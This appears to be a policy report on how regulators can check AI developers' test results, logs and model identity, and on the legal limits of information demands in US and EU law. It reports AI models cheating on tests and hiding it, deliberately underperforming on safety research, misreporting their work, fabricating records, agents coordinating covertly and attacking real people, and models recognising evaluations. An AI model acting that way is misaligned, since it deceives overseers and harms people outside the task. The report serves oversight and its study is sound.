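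Sometimes a developer acknowledges that the tested model differs from the released one. In early December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilitie* notes that the tested model had its cyber safeguards disabled. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that AISI had used a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards. A regulator would have to test the public version separately.

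The remaining check is to send the same prompts to the supplied copy and the public service and compare the answers. Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a hidden instruction could make a model give a false name, and that models answered questions about their own size or rounding correctly less than 5% of the time. Software trained to recognise a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling a model from its rounded copy.

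*API-TAIL* uses the weights to do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an auditor who has a copy of the advertised model and feeds it the public service's answers. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), the copy shows how surprising that word was. The auditor then scores the whole answer:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the surprise of the word that the service returned, H is the average surprise under the model at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. An answer with a score near 0 is typical of the model, and one with a score above 3 is very unusual. Honest services use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. To correct for this, the auditor finds the level of randomness that brings the average score to about 0, then counts the answers above 3 and compares the count with what honest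 settings produce.

TokenRhythm tested this on two open models with 27 billion and 31 billion weights. The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. When a service secretly answered one request in ten with another model, the method detected it from 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing.

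In one case, the method missed a substitute almost every time, even with 400 requests. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. This failure matters a good deal for an inquiry because a developer that handed over last month's build would probably present a similar case. The method also fails if the service treats auditors differently. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A regulator can make that harder by writing new questions and using ordinary accounts.

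### Do the developer's test results hold up?

Once engineers know which model they have, they can check the developer's scores by marking the old transcripts again or by rerunning the tests. Marking the transcripts again catches arithmetic errors, a faulty marking program and results that the developer left out of the average without saying so. Rerunning the tests catches a lucky result or one that depended on settings the developer did not mention. Both checks require the prompts, the marking code, the settings and every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

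Transcripts matter because a model can pass a test by cheating, and a table of scores would not show it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's test systems. AISI used an automatic detector to look for cheating and treats its count as a minimum.

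A rerun requires the developer to keep the same model available after releasing a newer one, which Charnock and colleagues call stable access. It may also require a secure laboratory. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them acted against real people outside the task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute could resume most testing only around the end of September, with tighter controls on internet access. Those controls are sensible, but a rerun under them differs slightly from a test in which the agents could browse freely.

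Neither marking nor rerunning will reveal a test that the developer should have run but didn't. Rerunning a badly designed test will also produce the same misleading score.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice in one conversation out of 1,000. A regulator that ran 300 test conversations would have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the regulator would need about 2,995 runs, the smallest n for which 0.999ⁿ is below 0.05.

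If n runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A developer that reports no failures in 300 runs has therefore shown only that the rate is probably below 1%. For a product with ten million conversations a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 100,000 bad conversations a day.

Suppose the developer reports a failure rate of 1%, and the regulator finds 18 failures in 1,000 runs instead of the expected 10. If the true rate is 1%, chance alone would produce 18 or more failures about 1.4% of the time. This is a good reason to ask questions but weak proof of a false report, partly because the calculation treats the developer's 1% as exact. If that figure came from 10 failures in the developer's own 1,000 runs, chance affected both results. If the true rate was the same in both sets of runs, the regulator would get 18 or more of the 28 total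 failures about 9% of the time.

A regulator that checks 50 accurate figures this way has about an even chance that at least one will look as bad as the 1.4% result, so it should decide in advance which figures matter most, or repeat the test on any that look wrong.

These sums are valid only if every run is independent, and in practice many are not. Testers repeat prompts because a model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. But if the regulator's 1,000 runs consist of 100 prompts repeated ten times, all 18 failures could come from two prompts that each failed nine times. A developer whose set contained only one such prompt would have honestly reported a 0.9% failure rate. Adding new prompts therefore improves the estimate more than repeating old ones.

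Differences in test settings can change the result by more than the effect the regulator is looking for. If a model fails on 1% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who allows five attempts at each prompt will record a failure rate of 4.9%. Marking errors can also change the result. If a marking program wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a true failure rate of 1% will be recorded as about 2%, which would be more than enough to explain the 18 failures.

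Even the description of a task can change the score. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. Before accusing anyone, engineers should reproduce the developer's number with the developer's settings, then change one thing at a time.

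### Are the logs and written answers complete?

Tests cannot show what happened to real users, so engineers also need to sample the logs. They should choose the dates and draw the records at random themselves, because a developer's selection may leave out the worst ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited METR's investigation to a single week of an episode that lasted two months, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. METR could not have found the beginning of the episode in that week's logs, because the agents had started leaving notes for one another well before then, in May, as Shivam describes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

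Random sampling misses records that the developer deleted or never kept. A regulator could look for gaps by holding, say, 200 conversations through ordinary accounts and later searching the logs for them. If 1% of records were missing at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 would be missing. But a dishonest developer would delete only the embarrassing records, so some of the regulator's conversations should be ones that would embarrass the developer.

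If AI models help read the sample, as they did for METR, they add another source of error. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that METR's AI readers were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. People should therefore read a random selection of the transcripts the AI marked as harmless. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, the AI has probably missed something in fewer than 1% of all the transcripts it marked as harmless.

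Internal messages can show that a developer's answer is accurate but incomplete. If the developer reports three safety tests and an engineer's message mentions a fourth, the regulator knows to demand the fourth. Checking answers against messages finds little if staff avoided writing about a problem or never noticed it. A whistleblower can point to a gap that nobody wrote down, but may have a grievance or know only part of what happened, so a tip is best used to find a document or test result that someone can check.

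Checking a developer's records against each other can also fail when AI agents wrote the records. OpenAI's document on its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes audits that caught models inventing replacement records without telling the user. A developer could pass on a false test report in good faith, and its employees' messages would agree with the report because the employees had believed it. Engineers would have to compare the report with server records that the agent could not edit.

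### Testing again after release

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about how often a chatbot refuses requests would lapse if the developer added a new filter.

Regular tests of the public service can catch a developer that behaves well only during inspections, as well as accidental damage from an update. A regulator might run 1,000 fresh prompts every week against a service with a known failure rate of 1% and raise an alarm at 16 or more failures. If the true rate doubled, one week's test would detect the change about 84% of the time. If nothing changed, there would still be an alarm in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year, so the regulator should retest before writing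 to the developer.

These tests will miss faults in earlier versions, faults that appear only after weeks of conversation with one user, and faults that appear only in a group of customers that the test accounts do not resemble.

### Can a model tell that it is under test?

All of this testing assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes that assumption less safe. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Models sometimes behave differently when they think they are being observed. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the AISI report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.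 The technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some of these changes came faster than AISI had expected.

In an OpenAI study of six models, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how often agents respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly comparable records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). One would expect the opposite if models behave better when they suspect a test.

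The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. When a model correctly worked out that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, and so had reason to distrust the warning, it succeeded 22.8% of the time. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that this was an evaluation, scores did not change significantly. Naming the right purpose raised scores substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered them substantially. The matching between test and real cases was approximate, and six models from one company is a small sample.

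A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from a test score, since it may not know whether the score is too high or too low. OpenAI found that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so a test can still help rank models. It is less reliable for deciding whether a developer has met a fixed limit such as 1%.

More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI warns that a setting that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognise even replays of real conversations from small inconsistencies. A regulator could also ask how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In its own audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internals and linked this suspicion to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, but gave little indication of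 how the choices changed, as cheema (2026) complains in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The regulator could use a request for information to obtain a comparison of the model's choices with and without the suspicion, if Anthropic has made one.

AISI's experience gives regulators reason to be cautious when developers argue that bad behaviour in a test does not count because the model knew that nothing was real. In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this belief. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend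 treating such behaviour as important evidence regardless of what the model wrote about simulations.

### The Volkswagen precedent

A company can cheat a test it can predict, as car regulators learned in 2015. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test, which took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published pattern of speeds. The software checked whether signals such as speed, running time and steering wheel position matched the test, and turned the emissions controls fully on only when they did. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

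Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and recalled cars for a supposed repair. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

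An AI developer could cheat in much the same way, by recognising a regulator's account and sending its prompts to a safer version of the model. The regulator can guard against this by using ordinary accounts and unpublished prompts, just as a car can be tested on the road. When tests go through a special API, the European Commission can have the developer switch off logging for the same purpose.

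The comparison with Volkswagen is weaker when the model itself recognises the test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive, so investigators could find the code and ask who had approved it. A model can develop evaluation awareness without anyone writing it in, and this awareness has grown as models have become more capable, so there may be no incriminating messages to find. A developer is closer to Volkswagen if it knows of a large gap between test results and real use but reports only the flattering figure, and messages between its staff could show that.

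Harm from a chatbot is also harder to measure than car emissions. Nitrogen oxides are the same gases in a laboratory and on a motorway, and an instrument can measure them. People have to judge whether a chatbot's advice was harmful, and real conversations never quite match the test prompts. In addition, Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner than they were, while OpenAI's six models looked worse in the test than in use.

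### Can each side keep its secrets?

A secure enclave could let a regulator test a model without seeing the developer's weights or revealing its own test questions, which each side wants to keep private. The enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that in principle even the machine's owner cannot read it.

The two sides first agree on a program to run the test, and both inspect it. The chip loads the program and signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends its encrypted weights to the enclave, and the regulator sends its encrypted questions. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, perhaps the number of failures and the fingerprint of the weights.

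This prevents the developer from reading the questions and the regulator from copying the model, but it does not show that the public uses the same weights. To show that, the developer would have to run its public service in enclaves too, or the regulator would have to rely on the comparisons described earlier. If the output is only a count of failures, engineers also have no transcripts to check for cheating or a broken test, so the agreed output should probably include some.

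Enclaves can handle large models. Nvidia has built the technology into its AI chips since the H100, and in a 2024 benchmark that included a 70-billion-weight model, it slowed most requests by less than 7%. There is less evidence from actual evaluations. In a 2024 trial with Anthropic and AISI, the non-profit OpenMined used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret one. Charnock and colleagues write that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

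Security is the larger worry in an inquiry, because the company under suspicion may own the building that houses the computer. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack needs physical access, which a developer has to its own machines, and a developer with the stolen keys could fake the signed statement. A regulator would be wise to put the enclave in a data centre that neither side controls.

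Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics rather than on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. The regulator can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. If a developer used these proofs on its public service, it could not secretly switch models, though it could still change a system prompt or filter that the proof did not cover.

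The proofs are slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 test answers would take about ten days on the same equipment, even if each answer required only one such proof, and the most advanced models are much larger. Cai and colleagues also found that these proofs require substantial resources for large models, and considered enclaves more promising if developers adopt them. A proof also wouldn't show whether an answer was safe or whether the model had recognised the test.

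## On what legal grounds can a developer refuse or narrow a demand?

A developer might argue that a demand is irrelevant or too burdensome, that it exposes trade secrets or personal data, that it forces the company to incriminate itself, that it punishes speech, or that the evidence lies outside the regulator's territory. Companies have raised such objections for about a century. Courts in the US and the EU have mostly sided with the regulator, though they have sometimes changed how the company must comply. No court appears to have ruled on a regulator's demand for a model's weights, so any conclusion about models is a prediction based on cases about newspapers, salt, plastics and social media.

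### Relevance and burden in American law

The starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946). The official who enforced federal wage law had demanded payroll and distribution records from two newspaper publishers to find out whether the law covered them and whether they had broken it. The publishers called this a fishing expedition. The Court held that Congress must have authorised the investigation, the documents must be relevant to it, and the agency's description of them must be "adequate, but not excessive". The agency does not need a pending charge or the "probable cause" that police need for a search warrant.

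In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court condensed earlier case law into the test that American judges still use. The FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court upheld the demand because the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant. It added that a company should ask the agency to narrow a demand before objecting in court, which the salt producers had not done. The federal appeals court in Washington held in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) that a company claiming a demand is too burdensome must show that compliance would unduly disrupt or seriously hinder its normal business.

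Suppose the FTC is investigating one chatbot's dieting advice and demands the weights of every model the developer has trained since 2022. The developer can identify each file, so the demand is not vague, and copying the files takes far less work than searching a million emails. The developer has a stronger objection on relevance, because the weights of a coding model would reveal little about the chatbot. In a 1924 case against American Tobacco, the Supreme Court refused to let the FTC search all of a company's papers "in the hope that something will turn up". A judge would probably limit the demand to the model versions that ran the chatbot during the period under investigation.

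A demand for one specified test, such as giving 10,000 prompts about dieting to the March version of a model, would easily meet the relevance requirement. If each answer cost five cents, the test would cost $500, which would be a weak basis for claiming undue burden. The developer would have a better burden argument if its engineers had to spend weeks rebuilding the March version. But its best objection would be that the FTC has no authority to order a new test.

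### Necessity and stated reasons in EU law

The closest EU precedents come from competition law, which lets the Commission demand the information it needs to investigate a suspected breach. These precedents help in interpreting the AI Act but do not settle its meaning, because the Act has its own wording.

In 2021, the chip maker Qualcomm lost a challenge to a European Commission demand for information. NDTV (2021) quotes the Court of Justice as saying that "it is for the Commission to decide" whether an item of information is necessary. But the information must correlate with the suspected infringement, according to Stibbe's *Qualcomm loses General Court battle over request for information*, a law firm note on the earlier ruling in the case.

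A dispute with Meta tested that limit. The Commission suspected Facebook of abusing its market power through its use of data and its Marketplace service. According to *T-451/20*, a set of slides on the case (Alessi, 2026), the Commission first asked for categories of internal documents in 2019 and received only a handful. It then demanded every document that contained certain search terms. After months of talks, it cut the number of people whose files Meta had to search from 58 to three. Meta, which faced a possible penalty of €8 million a day if it refused, still handed over almost a million documents.

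Meta and the Commission also disagreed about the number of search terms. According to the Irish Examiner's *Meta hits out at EU investigations over 'aberrant' requests for information*, Meta counted about 2,500 in the data case and 600 in the Marketplace case. The Commission's lawyer put the number in the hundreds and said Meta itself had chosen many of them for its first reply.

In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (2023), Meta challenged a Commission request for documents and lost at first instance in the EU General Court. As Alessi explains, the Commission had to describe the suspected practices and the products concerned, but it did not have to justify each search term. It was enough that, when it made the request, it could reasonably suppose the documents would help its investigation. The court reviewed only the search terms Meta had specifically challenged, and a successful challenge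 would have removed only those terms.

Meta appealed, but Advocate General Rantos, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concluded that the Commission's demands were lawful even though they captured many irrelevant documents (summarised in CJEU, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026). He also rejected a purely numerical test for whether a demand is excessive. His opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled yet.

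Companies have a better chance of resisting a demand when the Commission explains it poorly. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a demand that HeidelbergCement answer a very long questionnaire, because the Commission had described its suspicions too vaguely for such a late stage of its investigation.

If courts apply the same reasoning to the AI Act, the AI Office could most easily defend a demand for weights by naming a suspected fault, such as a hidden backdoor, and explaining why tests through an API might miss it. Citing "systemic risk" in general terms might be too vague, and an inquiry into a missing copyright summary would hardly need the weights. A test of the filter in long conversations would be much easier to justify, and the Commission probably would not have to give a reason for each prompt. A developer would also have an argument that Meta lacked, because the Commission's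 2026 rules require access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. If it defeated the demand for weights, it would still have to provide the API.

### Trade secrets and the risk of theft

Regulators often need a company's secrets, so the law generally requires officials to protect those secrets instead of letting the company withhold them. In a 1979 case about the Federal Reserve, the US Supreme Court repeated the rule that there is no absolute privilege for trade secrets. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy, which the General Court counted among the safeguards protecting Meta.

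Confidentiality affects how a company hands over evidence more than whether it hands it over. In 2020 Meta asked the president of the General Court to suspend the Commission's demands, partly because the search terms would pick up private correspondence. The president refused, but ordered a separate procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Meta's business. Meta would place them in a virtual data room, where a small number of officials could examine them with Meta's lawyers present before deciding which to add to the case file. The Commission later wrote this procedure into its decisions.

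The data room protected personal information, and no court has decided whether a developer can insist on similar protection for model weights. The argument for it looks strong. Unlike someone who obtains a leaked memo, a thief with a copy of the weights could run the whole model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Meta could ask for irrelevant documents back, but a developer could never be sure that no copy of its weights remained. A developer that asked an EU judge to suspend a demand would have to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and theft of the weights could plausibly qualify.

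That argument is much stronger against a demand to copy the weights than against a demand to use them. A judge could let the regulator's engineers run white-box tests on the developer's servers, or on a machine in a neutral data centre. The regulator would then have to explain what it could do only with its own copy. It might reply that the developer could watch or tamper with tests run on the developer's servers.

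### Is a test result a confession?

American companies cannot refuse a demand on the ground that the evidence would incriminate them. *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt* both say that corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, and *Oklahoma Press* adds that an officer cannot use the privilege to withhold the company's records. An engineer can still refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them personally.

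Under EU law, a company can refuse to give the European Commission answers that amount to admitting a breach, because the Commission has to prove the breach itself. The Court of Justice set this rule in *Orkem*, a 1989 case about a suspected cartel in thermoplastics. The company must still supply facts and documents, even if they help to prove a breach. The Commission could ask Orkem, for example, when meetings took place and who attended, but could not ask it to admit that their purpose was to fix prices.

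If the AI Office asks a developer to run 10,000 prompts and the model gives dangerous answers to 400, the developer could object that it was forced to create the main evidence against itself. The AI Office could reply that the 4% failure rate is a fact, and *Orkem* allows it to demand facts. It could also cite *Saunders v United Kingdom*, in which the European Court of Human Rights said in 1996 that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as a blood sample. A model's answers seem closer to a blood sample than to a confession, because no employee chooses them.

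The comparison is weaker when employees have to interpret the answers. An order to hand over raw transcripts should be lawful under *Orkem*, but a question such as "Why were your safeguards inadequate?" assumes a breach and asks the company to explain it. An order to mark which of the 10,000 answers broke the law would raise the same problem. The AI Office can avoid this dispute by marking the answers itself.

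### Speech and retaliation

In the US, the recipient of a demand can object that it is government retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. This objection has recently stopped several FTC demands. The best-known case involves Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors the media. In November 2023 it reported that companies' advertisements had appeared beside antisemitic posts on X. In May 2025 the FTC sent it a 16-page civil investigative demand that covered, among much else, its editorial methods and its contacts with other groups. A district judge blocked the demand that August.

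The FTC asked the D.C. Circuit to lift the block while it appealed, and lost two to one in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). A company normally can't challenge an FTC demand in court until the FTC sues to enforce it. The majority made an exception because this demand was already harming Media Matters. Other groups had stopped working with it, and its staff had held back from some reporting about the FTC.

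To prove retaliation, Media Matters had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the FTC's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech had caused the action. Only causation was in dispute at that stage. The majority relied on hostile remarks by people around the FTC's chairman and on a series of earlier demands and lawsuits against Media Matters. It also noted that the FTC had left out the legally required statement of the suspected violation. But it stressed that its decision was preliminary and the facts "presumably unique".

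The appeals court never gave a final ruling. The FTC withdrew the demand in April 2026, and the parties ended the case in May, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). *FTC Swears Off Media Matters' Boycott Probe, Forever* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC promised never to send Media Matters a substantially similar demand.

Other rulings have since made such challenges easier to bring. In April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that an anti-abortion group could challenge a state's demand for donor information in federal court before it was enforced. King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the demand itself was enough of an injury for the group to sue. The next month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups*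 (2026), a judge blocked FTC demands to two medical organisations because they were probably retaliatory. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the D.C. Circuit has also heard a related case from NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Still, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, says courts rarely refuse to enforce an agency's demand and almost never block one in advance.

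An AI developer could claim that a demand was retaliation for its public criticism of the government. It would not need to prove that a chatbot's answers are speech, which a federal judge in Florida left undecided in a 2025 lawsuit against Character.AI. But it would have to show that its criticism caused the demand, and a serious incident such as the Hugging Face attack gives the FTC an obvious lawful reason to investigate. METR might have a better claim than a developer because it publishes research and relies on people who talk to it in confidence. Publishing alone would not be enough, since the Supreme Court in *Oklahoma Press* rejected the newspapers' argument that press freedom exempted them from ordinary business law.

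EU law has no close equivalent. Meta accused the Commission of misusing its powers, and the General Court rejected that argument too.

### Companies and servers abroad

A company usually cannot refuse a demand just because the evidence is stored on a foreign server. In 2024 the Commission wanted access to staff email accounts at the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Nuctech argued that the accounts were on servers in China and that Chinese law prevented it from complying. In an interim ruling, the General Court's president declined to suspend the demand. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that an American court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce evidence even if foreign law bans disclosure, although the judge should consider the other country's interests.

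In Britain, whether a foreign developer can refuse to hand over documents held abroad depends on the statute behind the demand. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its main power to demand documents to get papers held abroad by KBR, an American company with no business in the UK. Three years later, the Court of Appeal let the Competition and Markets Authority demand documents from the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen under competition law.

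These cases suggest that the AI Office could demand access to a model sold in the EU even if its weights are in Texas. Whether the AI Act covers a model that the developer has never released is a separate question. Getting the developer to comply may be harder than establishing jurisdiction. Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring an information demand, but 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US court and its lawyers said it would not pay. A large developer would have more to lose by refusing, because it has European customers and revenue.

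Remote testing would let the Commission examine a model without moving a copy out of the US. But it might still conflict with American export controls, because the June 2026 order against Anthropic also barred foreign nationals from using its models.

### Personal data in logs

Privacy law does not let a developer refuse a valid demand simply because its logs contain personal data. The GDPR permits a company to disclose such data when EU or national law requires it. In the Meta case, the General Court held that the Commission needed neither the consent of the people named in the documents nor the removal of their names. The court also refused Meta's request to use the data room for business documents that contained personal information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Rantos agreed, partly because the documents Meta cited contained no sensitive data.

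A developer could reasonably argue that a demand for a month of chatbot logs is disproportionate unless the regulator accepts a random sample with names removed. The logs could include millions of customers, many of whom discuss their health, whereas Meta had to search the files of three senior staff.

In a private copyright lawsuit in the United States, news publishers asked OpenAI for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand them over with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. When a regulator is studying self-harm, removing names may not protect users' privacy, because someone who describes their school, family and illness may still be recognisable. The regulator may have to read those conversations on the developer's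 premises or in a data room.

### Does a power over records cover evidence that does not exist yet?

The older cases mostly assumed that the evidence already existed. In *Oklahoma Press*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited its summary of the law to "the production of corporate records and papers". A model's answer to a prompt nobody has tried is not a record in the ordinary sense. No leading case decides whether an agency with a general power to obtain information can make a company generate such an answer.

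*Morton Salt* goes a little further, because the salt producers had to write new reports. One producer warned that if the FTC won, the agency could make car companies file automobiles with their reports. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the FTC's power would stop "considerably short" of that, but declined to define the limit.

A developer could argue that a model's weights, like the automobile, are not a written report and so can't be demanded under a 6(b) order. That argument seems right. A report on a new test is harder to classify. It consists of words and numbers, and the FTC could point out that the salt producers also had to do some work before they could write their reports. But they only had to find out what they had already done, while the developer would have to run an experiment. The automobile remark does not directly limit civil investigative demands (CIDs), which can cover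 physical objects, but the developer could still argue that a CID reaches only what the developer already has or knows.

A similar problem arose in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the government could not make it build something new. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the objection. Running a finished model requires far less of a company than writing new software, so a regulator's demand would be easier to defend on this point. But the Apple order came from a judge in a criminal investigation, under a different law.

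A regulator might also argue that a model's answers are already in its weights. If the weights, prompt, settings and random choices are fixed, the computer should produce nearly the same answer every time, much as a spreadsheet totals a column. The developer could reply that nobody at the company knows the answer until someone runs the model, and that the regulator invented the prompt. The regulator's argument seems stronger when it wants to replay a conversation already in the logs, but new prompts seem to favor the developer.

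Whether a request for information can require new tests matters less in Europe. British law expressly lets Ofcom and the CMA order tests. In the AI Act, Article 91 covers documents and information, while Article 92 lets the Commission test a model itself. A developer could argue that because testing has its own article, a request under Article 91 cannot require new tests. But the Commission could then demand access under Article 92, and developers of models with systemic risk must already evaluate them, so having no results to hand over might itself be a breach.

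The FTC has no such text to rely on. It could try to avoid the problem by demanding access to the model and having its own engineers enter the prompts. The developer would then not have to create evidence itself, but a judge would have to decide whether a civil investigative demand can make the developer produce a model running on its own servers.

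## Can an inquiry finish before the model is replaced?

An inquiry usually can't finish before the model is replaced. Inquiries into AI companies have tended to take a year or more to publish a result, while Anthropic replaced its most capable public model twice between June and November 2026. Much of the evidence stays useful, because replacing a model doesn't undo an earlier breach of the law. The delay matters most when a regulator wants to know whether the product people are using today is safe.

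### Five inquiries and one family of models

Anthropic offers each recent version of its best model in two forms, Mythos for approved organisations and Fable for the general public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came out on 9 June. The 5.1 models followed on 1 September and the 5.2 models on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026). The gaps were 84 and 69 days, or about 11 weeks on average. The last column below shows roughly how many new versions a developer would release during each inquiry at that pace.

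| Inquiry | First step | Outcome by early December 2026 | Length | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante, ChatGPT | March 2023 | €15 million fine in December 2024, annulled in March 2026 | 21 months | 8 |
| European Commission, X's advertising, data access and design | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025 | 24 months | 9 |
| FTC, AI partnerships | January 2024 | Staff report in January 2025 | 12 months | 4 |
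| FTC, companion chatbots | September 2025 | No findings published | 15 months so far | 5 |
| Ofcom, Grok on X | January 2026 | No provisional finding | 11 months so far | 4 |

The estimate rests on only two gaps, and many developers update less often. But the table also leaves out some of the delay. The FTC finished its partnership study within a year largely by reading contracts, which is quicker than examining a model. And X's users had to wait for a remedy even after the fine. The Commission approved the company's plan to correct its violations only in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026), 31 months after opening the case.

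A product can also change within days. Sexualised Grok images began flooding X on 31 December 2025, and X restricted the feature on 8 January, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Ofcom had moved unusually fast, but X still restricted the feature a day before the regulator's first deadline for the company.

A replaced model may remain in use, however. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still lists Mythos 5.1 among the models that security teams can apply to use. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it. An inquiry into Opus 4.8 would therefore still concern some answers that Fable's customers receive.

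### What the reply periods mean on that calendar

The FTC gave the chatbot companies 45 days to answer its 2025 orders. On that timetable, it would have had to send an order about Fable 5.1 by 25 September, 24 days after the launch, to get an answer before the model's successor appeared. For Fable 5, the deadline would have been 18 July. Export controls had kept that model offline for 19 days, so the public would have been using it for only about 20 days by then. Before either date, someone would have had to notice a fault, the staff to write the questions and the commissioners to vote.

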